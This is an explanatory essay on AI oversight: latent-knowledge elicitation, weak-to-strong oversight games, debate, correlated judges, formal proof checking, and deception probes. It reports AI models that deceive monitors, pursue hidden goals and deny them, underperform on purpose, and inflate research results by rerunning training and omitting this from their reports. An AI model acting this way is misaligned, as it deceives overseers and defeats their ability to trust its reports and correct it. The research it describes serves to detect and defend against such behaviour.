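People can give reliable labels only in cases they understand. In those cases a person's belief matches the truth, so a reporter that states the truth and one that states what a person would believe both fit the labels perfectly and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the answer.

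Training favours the human simulator when some labels are wrong. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, the human simulator can still match all 1,000 labels, so its loss can approach zero. The direct translator disagrees with the 20 wrong labels, so its average loss is about 0.10 even if it learns to give every answer with 98% confidence. Training on labels is a form of imitation, and it rewards copying people's mistakes, as it does with popular myths.

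*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the argument to a chatbot. When a user asks whether it is now completely honest, the chatbot says yes, because the user will probably believe that. When the user asks for a superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on people the user already dislikes.

### How well the argument holds up

The argument assumes that the model has information people lack. This is plausible when a model makes predictions that people can't, and the experiments with invented facts showed that models can recognise a fact before they can state it. But the model's information can also be wrong, and even a perfect translator would then pass on the error.

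The assumption about labels is easier to attack, because developers can look for better ones. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do so, and find a possible failure in each:

1. **Let the trickster label the video.** A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then records what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer now gets some labels wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an extremely careful viewer, who thinks of every trick a person could invent. It would still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.
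2. **Let AI assistants teach people.** People who understand more can label harder cases. But a model that explains its knowledge may cost far more to train than one that only makes predictions. For example, it may be much cheaper to predict how a protein folds than to explain why it folds that way.
3. **Search for the best way to revise people's picture of the world.** People would adopt whatever changes most improved their predictions. But the best picture might have no place for familiar things such as diamonds, and then people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was there.

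Another approach is to keep the labels and add a reward that favours honesty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding answers that vary with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations that fit the video, and answer as if it were real.

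These replies show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible failure. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they think an honest one is plausible because the AI already understands the situation. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which of the two reporters training produces.

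### When the overseer is weaker

Even an honest overseer can fail if the model it checks is much more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly the chance of failure rises as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat it, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

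They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when more ability no longer helped. The Elo formula used for the Among Us games also gives the overseer's chance of winning from the two players' ratings.

In this version of Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and try to find one mafioso. The villagers' detection ratings and the mafioso's deception ratings both rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the detection ratings rose faster. This is the opposite of what the Among Us ratings suggested.

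A weak overseer may still fail to catch a strong deceiver. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. By the formula, the overseer wins 91% of the time against an equally capable opponent, 50% against one 400 points more capable, and 9% against one 800 points more capable.

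Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If the total gap is 400 points, splitting it into two steps of 200 gives the overseer a 200-point lead at each step. The overseer wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step. If the total gap is 800 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time. Adding steps helps at first because each overseer faces a smaller gap, but eventually it hurts because every step has to succeed.

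Using the ratings they measured, Engels and colleagues estimate that at a gap of 400 points, oversight with the best number of steps would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% of the time in debate. The two figures aren't comparable, because villagers who play at random almost never win, while a debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. As the gap grows, success becomes rarer in Mafia and approaches 50% in debate.

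These estimates go well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 300 points apart. The chain also treats its steps as independent, although a flaw that one overseer misses may make the next overseer worse. And the models that played deceivers had only been prompted to deceive, not trained to.

### Letting two models argue

In the debate game, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a weaker model reads the transcript and picks the winner. The hope is that a judge that couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when one of the debaters points it out.

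Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better on questions from *TruthfulQA*, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. They expected this, because a stronger debating model makes a better case for the true answer as well as the false one. They found a similar pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, general ability made little difference to how well judges or debaters did.

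This is only modest evidence for debate. Each set had just 20 question-answer pairs, and a more capable judge may know more of the answers. Engels and colleagues add that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Early judges did very badly when no opponent argued the other side. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) asked models whether answers to exam questions were correct, before and after showing them an argument for the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. More capable judges were only slightly harder to mislead.

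However, the judges in the 2024 experiment had to answer in a single token, with no chance to reason. The models that wrote the arguments also weren't knowingly lying, because they had been told that the verdict they were defending was already proven. More recent judges seem harder to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rarely accepted a larger model's wrong answers, though it could also question the larger model.

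### Judges with the same blind spots

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false claims get past both. That rises to 8% if they miss the same claims twice as often as chance would predict, and to 20% if they miss exactly the same claims, in which case the second judge adds nothing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash often made the same mistakes about stock prices, which puts them somewhere between independence and complete overlap.

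Political censorship creates a more predictable overlap. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) used 90 sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. An overseer with only such models would not get a reliable warning by adding more judges. The researchers therefore used a Claude model, which doesn't share the censorship, to decide which answers were false.

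Judges may also favour answers like their own, which might explain why the models that Song and colleagues tested gave their own work such high marks. But a judge would also give a wrong answer full marks if it held the same false belief, whoever wrote the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a judge's marks for its own wrong answers with its marks for equally wrong answers by other models.

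Shared mistakes may also make a judge easier to exploit, which is one possible reason verifiers as large as the prover did poorly in the prover-verifier games.

### Giving the work to a mechanical checker

A mechanical checker doesn't have these weaknesses. The checker in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that a Lean version of the proof followed the next day.

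The Lean checker rejects a proof with a gap, even one persuasive enough that many AI graders would approve it. The checker also doesn't need to improve as the prover becomes more capable.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. Somebody also has to state the claim formally, which is possible for a conjecture and for some properties of software, but not for "this drug is safe enough" or "this research idea is new".

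### Showing the checker labelled errors

When no program can decide what is correct, developers can still train a checker on examples of known errors, though getting enough reliable labels is difficult. The theorem on negative examples explains why such examples help, and prover-verifier games show that fresh examples of deceptive solutions can make a verifier much harder to fool.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found an easy way to produce labelled examples of honest and dishonest replies. They took conversations in which an assistant had already given an answer known to be true or false, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie if the first answer was false, and "No" is a lie if it was true. The label depends only on the conversation, so the researchers could use the same examples with any model. Their dataset, which also includes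 conversations from deception games and other sources, has 163,016 examples, half of which contain a falsehood. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They trained detectors on these examples and tested them on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Accuracy kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off. However, most of the examples are artificial, and few contain the written reasoning that current models produce. The approach also needs cases where people already know what is false, so it doesn't remove the worry about labels in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

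### Reading a model's internal activity

These detectors also had the advantage of using the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple probes on the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples in which a prompt told the model to be honest or dishonest. On statements and actions from Among Us, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The deception score may overstate how well the probes detect deception, because they may partly have been recognising the impostor role. The deception labels closely matched that role, and an impostor's instructions include its role.

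Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a more realistic test with agents that use software tools. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer as "No" and then as "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

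| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best monitor reading only the agent's actions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes' seemingly tiny lead matters more when false alarms must be rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. It was also far cheaper to run. But the monitors weren't allowed to read the agent's reasoning, which might have revealed its plans, and some leading commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

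False alarms remain a problem even at a rate of 1%. An agent that takes 10,000 innocent steps would trigger about 100 of them, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

### A test of the latent-knowledge worry

Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes close to testing which kind of reporter training produces. They used models that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. Two of these models can give the same denial of a goal that only one of them has. A human reader can't tell which denial is false, so a detector that had learned to simulate a human reader could only guess, for an AUROC of 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.995.

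The probe was trained on conversations in which a reader could tell that a statement was false, but it also worked where a reader couldn't tell. This is good evidence that training on cases people understand can produce a detector that tracks what the model believes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people easily understand what a hidden goal is, while the hardest cases in *Eliciting latent knowledge* involve facts for which people have no concepts.

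The results also varied between models. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of eight models with hidden goals, but only 0.63 on one trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The score for that model rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't really believe it has the goal without such a reminder.

One of the eight recommended a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers and 2% of its denials to users of the free service. An auditor who tested only the free service would probably have found nothing.

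It isn't clear how much of this success requires a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities the models gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective on hidden goals of this kind, so the success may also depend on details of the training.

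These probes detect only statements that the model believes to be false, so they would miss a myth that the model believes, as the Among Us probes would. Hollinsworth and colleagues also don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading.

### Research reports that overstate their results

Misleading omissions are a particular problem in research, where no program can check whether a report is fair. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-designed method that the models had never seen.

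GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After the researchers corrected for the slowdown and counted only the allowed changes, the figure was 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

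Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue. The reports described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, were based on existing work, or both. These omissions are much closer to the vagueness of the Among Us impostors than to a lie. A detector of false statements could therefore miss them, and a judge who read only the final report could not know about the extra runs. The researchers caught the problem because they had the full record of the models' actions and reasoning.

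The behaviour may not have been deliberate deception. Owen and Bye can't say how far it reflects cheating, confusion or incoherence, although both models recognised, according to their records, that the repeats would inflate their scores. Either way, a person has to check everything. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that apparently remembered the human method from its training data, did better but didn't mention where its method came from.

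### Christiano's warning and its critics

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field reports his warning that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) adds his point that systems can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This behaviour is much like that of the human simulator.

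Christiano considers the danger severe. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the estimate for the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

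These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and no experiment could confirm them directly. The claim about gaming is better supported, since the models in Epoch AI's test did something very similar. But Christiano blames rewards for high scores rather than imitation. A model that never learned from human text could also learn to exploit a weak grader.

Others are less worried about present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned". The post predates Christiano's lectures by a year and also expresses great concern about future models, so the disagreement is mainly about how bad things already are.

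AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* challenges the expectation of very rapid progress, arguing that the evidence for automated AI research comes mostly from narrow tasks with easily checked results. In two case studies with unpublished research questions, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. If such research remains difficult for AI, people will have more time to build better checks. But slow progress wouldn't prevent models from gaming their graders. The models Sol and Fable inflated their results while failing at the task.
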